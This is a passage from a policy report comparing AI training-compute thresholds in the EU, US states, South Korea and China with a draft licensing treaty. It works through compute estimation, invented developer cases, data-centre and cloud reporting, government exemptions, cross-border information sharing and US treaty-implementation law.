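| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment | None, though the developer can contest the result |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original run and the developer's own later training | For most duties, annual revenue above $500 million, with affiliates |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | State of the art, and potential for wide and serious harm |
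| China's filing rules | None | Nothing | A service for the public in mainland China |
| MIRI draft, approval needed | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Each training run separately | Only techniques on an approved list |
| MIRI draft, ban | More than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Each training run separately | The treaty body may grant exemptions |

South Korea's number comes from the decree under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, explains that the two further tests apply as well, so a model must meet all three. (He writes the number as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed and not the size of a training run.)

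Two laws with the same compute threshold could still cover different models, because they may differ in which compute they count. The EU's count is the broadest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, cites a recital of the AI Act that includes compute used for "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". One of the recital's examples is generating synthetic data, which means using an existing model to write training material for a new one. California's list of what counts, which New York copied, does not mention generating data.

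Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The EU would count all 1.1 × 10^26, but a lawyer could argue that California's law counts only the 9 × 10^25 spent on training. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the two laws would appear to match, but this developer could still be above the threshold in the EU and below it in California.

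The MIRI draft also differs in applying its limits to each training run rather than to the model's running total. Developers would gain little by splitting their work into smaller runs, since every run above 10^22 FLOP needs the inspectors' approval and they could refuse the next one. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which has the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because people have already downloaded many large models, and governments can no longer prevent their use but might prevent large modifications.

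The MIRI draft also covers more kinds of model than the existing laws do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather is outside this category at any size. California and New York likewise cover only models with broad training data and a wide range of uses. Under the MIRI draft, a weather model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would need an exemption.

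### Estimating compute from a training plan

A developer can estimate the compute needed to train a language model from the planned number of parameters and training tokens. Parameters are the values inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs

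6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

An example from the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land reproduces, fits the formula. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold for general-purpose models. Another example is a model with only 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours to train, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate is based on hardware use and implies that the chips ran at about half their rated 16-bit speed.

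The formula can give a badly wrong result if an official uses the wrong parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the smaller count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues use. The larger count gives 6 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold. The formula also omits some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates, one from the model's design and one from the hardware, because a large gap between them could indicate an error or a false declaration.

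### Four invented developers

Suppose four companies sell their models in Europe and South Korea and operate them in California and New York.

- Developer A trained the model in the calculation above, with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and has annual revenue of $2 billion.
- Developer B used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has revenue of $80 million.
- Developer C used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, and then 3 × 10^25 on its own later training.
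- Developer D used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is the only one of the four with a public chatbot in China.

| Developer | EU | California and New York | South Korea | China | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | No filing | Banned |
| B | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Above the line, but the other tests also apply | No filing | Banned |
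| C | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, and a large one if revenue exceeds $500 million | Above the line, but the other tests also apply | No filing | Banned |
| D | General-purpose, without the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Must file | Banned |

Developer A earns four times California's revenue threshold for a "large" company, but this has no effect because the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. Developer B used 11 times as much compute as A, but is exempt from the main duties in both states because its revenue is too low. It does not have to write a safety framework or register in New York.

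Developer C exceeds the American compute threshold only because its later training counts, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If it planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining, but if it decided on the second stage only after the model had been on sale for six months, the law did not cover it until then.

The result changes again if a different company does the later training. That training uses more than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guidelines the second company would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that fixed figures apply where a company cannot know how much compute the original took. In California, neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither would have used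 or planned to use more than 10^26 operations itself. No developer would therefore be responsible for the finished model under SB 53, even though it would be the same as C's.

Developer D has used half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, but five times what the MIRI draft would allow anyone to use. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, a real model trained with about this much compute, as near the state of the art in August 2025. China's rules cover D only because it offers a public chatbot there, and they would cover the other three developers if they offered one too.

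### Revenue and the size of a company

Compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, while revenue is a rough measure of how much regulation its developer can afford. The legislatures that chose revenue were open about this. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the officials who recommend updates must try to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced frontier developers". The legislature also concedes in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

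Revenue is a poor measure even of resources. At the speed in the 16-chip example, B's run would take about 56 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $110 million, more than B earns in a year, so the money has to come from investors. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. An investor's revenue counts towards the $500 million only if the investor controls the developer or both are under common control. A company whose sales jump from $80 million to $900 million in one year also remains outside the category until the following January, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

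New York's original law came closer to measuring resources. It defined a large developer as a company that had spent at least $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). At the price assumed above, B would just have qualified. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, similarly covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. But spending tests become less effective as chips improve. If the price of computation halved, B's run would cost about $55 million and fall outside both definitions, although the model would be just as capable.

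The revenue test is easier to verify than a compute threshold because accountants check revenue every year, while no outsider routinely checks training compute. It also exempts companies that could not afford a compliance department, a reasonable aim for a law that mainly requires documents.

That aim cannot justify an exemption under a treaty. The MIRI draft makes no exception for small companies, and other parties to the treaty would have no reason to accept that a dangerous training run was lawful because the company had little revenue. California and New York would therefore have to drop the revenue test from any rule on who needs permission. They could keep it for setting application fees and fines.

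### How well compute tracks capability

Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It rises with capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and it concentrates regulation on well-funded companies. The evidence for the first reason is fairly strong for pretraining. They reproduce data on 231 language models showing that models from larger training runs predict the next word better. But compute predicts performance on individual tasks much less reliably, which matters to a regulator concerned about particular tasks, such as helping someone make biological weapons.

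Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 would take about 10^25 by the spring of 2027. The estimate is uncertain and concerns past models, but a fixed compute threshold would let through increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their proposed ban below the level they consider dangerous, partly to leave a margin for this progress. They would also ban research into better algorithms, since further progress would eventually use up that margin.

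None of the laws in the table counts only pretraining compute, which would leave out reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, and admit that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. If a model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, a fifth would be 2.2 × 10^25, enough to decide whether the model is above the American threshold. They note that the other leading developers had not published comparable details, so much of the public evidence comes from one company. A harder problem is that a modest amount of later training can greatly improve a particular skill, but a rule that adds up operations gives those operations no extra weight.

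*Inference-time computation.* Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems by working through long chains of reasoning before they answer. None of the laws in the table counts the computation this takes each time someone uses the model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside California's law whether it reasons for a second or a day. Changing the training threshold would not fix this, because the extra ability comes after training ends. A licensing authority would have to attach conditions to how developers run a model as well as how they train it.

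Distillation means training a small model on a large model's answers, which can preserve much of the large model's ability. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Commission's guidelines add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, which keeps distilled models within the Act. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the amended law has no such clause and neither does California's. A company that distils its own frontier model is already a frontier developer. But a company that buys millions of answers from a competitor's model to distil it could fall outside both state laws, because it may never come near 10^26 operations itself.

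ITIF, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and recommends judging AI by its performance instead. Regulators can measure performance only once a model exists, so they can't use it to decide whether a company may start a training run. Still, the four problems above show that falling below a threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.

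Proposals differ on which way a threshold should move. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's line to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and it would overload the regulator. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues want a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower. Both groups accept that algorithms are improving, and they disagree because they want the threshold for different purposes.

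A regulator that wants to spot new dangers early should watch the leading companies and raise its threshold as they advance. A treaty meant to keep a certain capability from existing anywhere has to lower its threshold as that capability becomes cheaper to develop, since the fifteenth company to reach it is as dangerous as the first. The advice to raise the EU's threshold is sensible for the AI Act, given its staff of about 125, but it would make the Act less useful to a state that had joined such a treaty.

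### Ways of bringing the thresholds together

The simplest remedy is for every state to use the same low threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover A, B and C but not D, while 10^24 would cover all four. Using the same one everywhere would also prevent a company from raising its threshold tenfold by moving its training from Paris to San Francisco. The states would have to agree on how to count compute, or they would still disagree about synthetic data.

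The number of applications, which is the usual objection to a low threshold, does not look unmanageable at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above that threshold in mid-2025, after several years of large training runs. Even if half of them had come in a single year, the world's licensing authorities would have received 25 to 50 applications in total, whereas China alone recorded 133 new filings in two months of 2026. But a technical review of a training run takes far longer than testing a chatbot's answers, and the number of large runs has surely grown since mid-2025. The approval band that begins at 10^22 FLOP would be much harder to staff, because 16 chips can complete a run of that size in about a week.

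A state could use tiers to apply light duties to small runs and strict ones to large runs. For example, it might require notice from 10^24 FLOP and a licence from 10^25, so D would give notice and the others would apply for a licence. The EU already has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25, though neither triggers a licence requirement. Notices from the lower tier would also help officials see whether companies were stopping just short of the upper one. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of compute encourages designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. A cluster of declared runs at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be a good reason to revise the definition.

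Designation by capability covers small models that turn out to be powerful. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, the EU can classify a model as having systemic risk whatever its compute, using criteria that include the size of the model and its training data. D could therefore come under the stricter duties. South Korea's extra capability tests, by contrast, can exempt a model over 10^26 FLOP, for instance because it is no longer state of the art, but cannot bring in a smaller one. The rules are therefore expected to reach only a very limited set of models, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The European version is clearly better for a treaty because it can only add to the models the compute threshold covers, unless a developer successfully contests a model's classification.

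But designation comes too late to serve as the main rule, because officials need a finished or nearly finished model to examine. They also need dependable tests, which Bailey found the United States still lacked in July 2026. Designation would work as a backstop. If a model performed far better than expected from its declared compute, the authority could investigate the declaration and require a licence for any further training of that model. It could then require licences for smaller runs that used the same methods.

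Each of these remedies requires someone with the power to change the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year or having it move automatically, such as by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Developer A would no longer be covered. An automatic threshold suits a regulator that tracks the leading developers, but in a licensing treaty it would reward escalation, because one company's enormous run would free smaller developers from the need for permission.

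The powers to update these thresholds vary widely. In the EU, the Commission can make a change, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. South Korea sets its number by decree, so the government can amend it without passing a statute. California's technology department can only make recommendations, and must prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Both would also be good criteria for a treaty. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may recommend changes in its annual reports from 2028, but its rulemaking power does not mention the thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027.

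None of these powers allows a threshold to change overnight, as the MIRI draft does. A statute could come close by letting the national authority lower its threshold as soon as the treaty body does, while leaving any increase to the legislature. Only reductions need to be fast, because a threshold that stays too high may let a dangerous run finish, while one that stays too low for six months delays some harmless work. The statute would also have to specify what happens to runs already under way when a lower threshold first covers them. Letting them continue would give developers a reason to start early whenever they expected a reduction, so the safer rule is to make developers pause and apply for a license.

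## Training runs, data centres and government projects outside the laws

A company can finish one of the largest training runs in the world before California, New York or China learns that it has begun. Suppose a company with headquarters in San Francisco, an office in New York and revenue of several billion dollars decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model at its own data centre in Texas, using 100,000 H100 chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a version of the MIRI draft on a book's website, rates each chip at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster performs

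100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3.4 × 10^24 a day. The company plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 88 days. It will use the model internally from 1 June and release it in America and Europe on 1 September. A Chinese developer carries out an identical project for a public chatbot in China.

| Date in 2027 | Stage | What an authority learns |
|---|---|---|
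| 1 January | No plan yet | New York has the company's registration, which mentions no training run |
| 18 January | Two weeks after the decision | The European Commission should have a notice with the estimated compute |
| 30 January | 30 days before training | A treaty with a 30-day review would require a declaration by now |
| 1 March | Training begins | Nothing new |
| 3 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
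| 30 March | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing new |
| 27 May | Training ends | Nothing new |
| About 1 July | Internal use | The Chinese developer files its chatbot, if filing takes the two months that officials claim |
| 30 July | Internal use | New York receives a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use |
| By the end of August | Internal use | California receives a similar summary, on the default schedule |
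| 1 September | Release | The company publishes its transparency reports |

The European date depends on the Commission's view that companies should estimate compute in advance. If the two-week period in Article 52 began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the company would have until 17 March, when the run would be nearly a fifth complete. The dates for New York and California may be too early, because a summary of risks need not state the model's size or when the company trained it.

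The treaty's date comes from *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, under which a state must report a run before it starts. The run is approved if the treaty body does not respond within 30 days, though the body can extend that period as often as it likes. The draft would ban the invented run, which would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after seven hours, but a treaty that licensed such runs could use the same timetable. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would pass the lowest in 25 seconds and the highest in three days. A duty to declare has to begin at the planning stage, because officials would have almost no time to act once a run had crossed the threshold.

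### Chips, data centres and cloud customers

None of the AI laws in the timeline makes the company declare its data centre. According to the notes to *Article V* from If Anyone Builds It, sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. The notes describe detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and difficult below 100. A reporting duty would therefore help officials mainly to learn who is using the chips at the largest sites and for what, but it might be their only way to learn that small sites exist.

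The United States came close to adopting a general reporting duty in 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. They would also have had to report their plans for the next six months and answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, a small burden for companies of that size.

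Under that rule, BIS would have heard about the hypothetical run on 15 January, about six weeks before training. But if the company had decided on 20 January, its next notice would have been due on 15 April, when the run was half finished. A treaty state that copied the rule would need to change it to require notice before each run instead of every quarter.

The cluster's theoretical maximum is 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the proposed threshold for hardware. About 1,000 more chips would put it over the threshold. Counting 8-bit operations, which the chips perform about twice as fast, would also put it over, and the proposal did not specify a number format.

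The rule proposed in BIS (2024) relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS appears never to have finalized the rule, and a regulation tracker still listed it as proposed in February 2026. The power to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the reporting requirement without a new statute as long as Congress keeps renewing that Act.

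A second proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their foreign customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that this was partly because foreign actors might use American chips to train large models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the proposal as not enacted. Even if it had been, officials would not have learned from it about American customers' training runs.

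BIS introduced a licence for some cloud computing in November 2026. Under the new export control, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. One H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, and the invented cluster has 132 times as many.

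The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can also apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule is a useful precedent because it makes permission depend on how much computing power a customer can use. But permission also depends on the customer's nationality, and an American company can train any model without a licence. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around existing export restrictions through third countries.

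The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A court might decide that the earlier advice was correct. A statute to carry out a treaty should therefore give the authority express power over computing services as well as chips.

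Two bills in Congress would require data centres to report their effects on the environment. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes one that covers sites needing at least 25 megawatts. A new site would have to submit estimates of its water and electricity use 180 days before it opened. The other would require annual reports from AI sites above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Both bills would cover the invented data centre, whose chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, but the reports would not show what it was training.

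The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires similar reports from most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Malaysia may go further, as its trade minister has promised to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A treaty state would have to require owners to register their clusters and report each one's location, number of chips and main users. *Article II* defines a cluster as any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if they are in one place, have fast connections or work together on the same task, so a company could not avoid registration by spreading its chips over several buildings. The threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the one BIS proposed in 2024, and a new office might struggle to register so many sites at once. The notes to *Article V* suggest starting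 with the largest clusters and giving owners of smaller ones more time.

The law would need to separately require cloud companies to report large customers. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but often does not know what the customer is using them for. The law could require the company to report whenever the rented chips could exceed the treaty's threshold at full speed, and require the customer to explain what it used them for. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.5 × 10^26 operations in 88 days, enough to require an explanation under any of the thresholds discussed above. These reports would not help officials check the invented company, because it owns its data centre. Officials would have to compare its declarations with records from its chip supplier and electricity company.

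### Military, intelligence and other state projects

If a defence ministry carried out the same training run, almost every entry in the timeline would disappear. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies, but not systems that also have a civilian use. Because it refers to systems and not to the models inside them, a lawyer might argue that the duty to notify a large model still applies. That argument would rarely help, because a ministry that trains a model for itself does not place it on the market.

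California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that trained a model for the Pentagon under a contract forbidding publication could therefore withhold its transparency report. New York's law applies only to nongovernmental bodies. In China, a military laboratory offers no public service that it would have to file.

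These exclusions make sense in laws that mainly protect consumers and the public from companies, but they would defeat the purpose of a licensing treaty, because rival governments worry about each other's military projects at least as much as about chatbots. If companies needed permission for large training runs and ministries did not, a state could move its most dangerous work into a ministry. *Article IV* therefore requires states to report their own runs on the same terms as private ones.

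The obvious precedent for an exclusion is the United States' nuclear inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets the country keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so the inspections were never meant to prevent it from having nuclear weapons. The same exclusion would defeat the main promise of a treaty that limited AI training by everyone. A government that wants an exclusion has to negotiate it in the treaty.

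Carrying out such a treaty would require a law that binds the government itself. The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 binds the Crown, the legal name for the British state. Nobody can prosecute the Crown under the Act, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful. An AI statute could do the same, and could require a ministry to get its licence from an office outside its chain of command, with staff cleared to read secret applications. A US president could impose similar rules on federal agencies by executive order, but a successor could revoke them.

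Secrecy would still cause problems at the international level. A government might be willing to declare the location, dates and compute of a military run but not its purpose. *Article IV* also requires the training code and supervised access to the data, and lets the treaty body refuse permission if the state provides too little access.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

If the company cancelled the September release and used the model only to automate its own research, New York and California would still receive their summaries. The Commission would already have its notice from January, but a company that never intended to sell the model in Europe would probably not have had to send one. The company would not have to file anything in China.

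California's law at least requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally. But the company decides what counts as extensive, and nobody outside it has to approve the result of the review.

Most federal activity concerns the release of models. The voluntary federal testing programme invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before release, as King & Spalding explain. A Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would require companies to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before introducing a model into commerce, but not to wait for its approval. For the invented model, these dates would be 2 August and 11 August, by which time the company would already have been using it for two months. If the company never released the model, neither date would apply.

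The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would reach further. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Training would still be lawful until the secretary suspended it, and the secretary would need evidence of imminent danger from a model that few people outside the company had seen.

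The bill's Democratic author may also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These would cover some of the invented company's research. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill.

To cover unreleased models, a treaty state would have to require a licence to start training. BIS's 2024 proposal has suitable wording, defining training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", with no condition about a market or a future customer. A company would then need a licence even if its plans for release changed. The state could keep exemptions for research, but only below the treaty's threshold.

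The licence should also require separate permission for internal use. Officials could decide whether to grant it after testing the finished model at the end of May. *Article IV* goes further and lets the treaty body pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. National law would have to require the company to comply.

### Legal authority to share information abroad

The last of the six questions is whether an authority that has this information may pass it to a foreign government or a treaty body.

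California's SB 53 gives the state little authority to share what companies report with a treaty body. State officials may send reports of critical safety incidents and warnings from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law lists no foreign or international recipient. That permission does not cover the summaries of risk from internal use, which the state must restrict to people with "a specific need to know". The documents most likely to mention an unreleased model might therefore not reach the federal government, let alone a treaty body. Officials could freely share what a company had published, but companies may redact trade secrets and security information first.

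A lawyer could argue that California does not prohibit sharing the reports outright. The law exempts them from public-records requests, which allows the state to withhold them but does not require it to. Few officials would want to rely on that argument to send a company's secrets abroad. New York modelled its law on California's, so its officials would also be wise to obtain express authority to share them.

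Federal law is more flexible about disclosure. BIS would have collected its 2024 reports under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. A president might reasonably determine this for information required by a security treaty. But the declarations would then depend on each president's judgement, and the other parties would want a more durable arrangement.

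The EU comes closest to having the authority it needs. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets the Commission and member states exchange it with regulators in other countries that have agreed to keep it confidential. A licensing treaty could include that agreement. But Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", which does not obviously include an international organisation. A short amendment could add international organisations.

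In China, Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information, and forbids them to disclose this information or provide it to others unlawfully. A statute authorising declarations to a treaty body would make it lawful to give the information to that body, though state secrets would need separate clearance.

American chemical weapons law provides a model for the missing clause. The 1998 implementing statute protects companies' confidential information from the public, but directs the government to provide it to the OPCW and other parties as the convention requires. An AI statute could name its treaty body in the same way. Alternatively, it could require licence applicants to consent to this sharing, but that would not cover reports from cloud companies or employees.

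The clause should come into force before the authority collects the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company could claim compensation when the government disclosed trade secrets it had promised to protect. The company could not claim for data it submitted when the law already provided for disclosure. California's existing files would therefore be riskier to share than new applications, although sending them to a body that kept them secret would do less damage than publishing them.

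How much companies object will also depend on what the treaty body does with the information. Under *Article IV*, the body keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge. The version by Scher and colleagues passes the information to the US and Chinese governments. A European developer could argue that this version fails the AI Act's requirement of adequate confidentiality, because the developer's training code might reach governments that support its competitors.

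## Who answers for the duty when states or the Union make the law

If the United States joined a licensing treaty and a company in Tennessee trained a model without permission, the other parties would hold the United States responsible, even if Congress had left the matter to the states. International law lets a federation carry out a treaty through its constituent states, but the federation answers for their failures. The European Union is a harder case, because its members have given it some of the powers that a licensing system would need and kept others.

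A country answers for treaty breaches by its states and cities. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police must tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. Most American police work for states and cities, so the country's compliance depends largely on them. Arizona's authorities did not tell two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom the state later sentenced to death for murder. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent Walter's execution while the case continued, and Arizona executed him the same day. The court's 2001 judgment went against the United States, not Arizona. The UN's International Law Commission adopted the same rule that year in its articles on state responsibility, which treat the conduct of a "territorial unit" as the conduct of the country.

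### Whether three states could carry a national duty

California, New York and Illinois could not carry out a licensing treaty for the United States even if they turned their reporting laws into licensing laws. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally binds a party across its entire territory. Two of the best-known American computing clusters are outside all three states: xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

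A state can regulate some out-of-state companies by setting conditions on what is sold within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. California could probably require a training licence for any model sold there. But if a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in Texas, California would have no sale to regulate, and courts are much more suspicious of state laws that directly control conduct in another state.

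Some treaties have special terms for federations. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in September 2024, lets a federal state limit its commitments to fit its division of powers, as long as the convention still applies to the central government. The central government then recommends the other provisions to its constituent states. In a licensing treaty, a clause like this would let companies move their training to a state that ignored the recommendation, so the other parties would have good reason to refuse it.

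States would also need the federal government to make the declarations, though California could collect the information. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their agreements with foreign powers.

Congress could still use state offices if the states agreed to take part. It cannot compel them, since the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could not make local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal nuclear regulator hands the licensing of many radioactive materials to states that ask for it and have adequate programmes, but licenses reactors itself. An AI statute could similarly let California's officials process some applications under federal criteria, with a federal office covering every state that did not volunteer.

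### Routes to a federal licensing law

The United States can join an international agreement in two main ways that involve Congress. Under the Constitution's treaty clause, two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president ratifies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 1997, by 74 votes to 26. For a congressional-executive agreement, both houses pass an ordinary law approving the deal. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. The method also has a precedent in arms control, since Congress used it in 1972 to approve an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers.

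Whether the United States joined by treaty or by congressional-executive agreement, it would need a statute to bind companies. Congress can put the licensing rules in the same law that approves a congressional-executive agreement. With a treaty, the president can wait to ratify until Congress has passed the rules. The Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986, but the United States ratified it only in 1988, after Congress had made genocide a federal crime. If the United States had also waited for a statute before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would not have missed its first declaration.

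Three Supreme Court cases determine how much such a statute can do.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) concerned a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Lower courts had struck down an earlier federal law protecting migratory birds as an intrusion on the states. The Supreme Court upheld a new law because it carried out a valid treaty, so a treaty can support legislation that Congress might otherwise lack the power to pass. Congress would rarely need the treaty power to regulate frontier AI, since it can regulate interstate commerce, and developers buy chips and sell models across state lines. The treaty power would be most useful for a model that its developer never sold.

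President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to obey an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their consular rights. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that he could not turn the treaty duty into binding domestic law by himself. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, in August 2008, in breach of America's international obligations. A president who signed an AI treaty likewise could not make it binding on companies by memorandum.

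*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The chemicals burned the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed her conviction. Most of the justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover ordinary local crime. Three would have found the prosecution unconstitutional.

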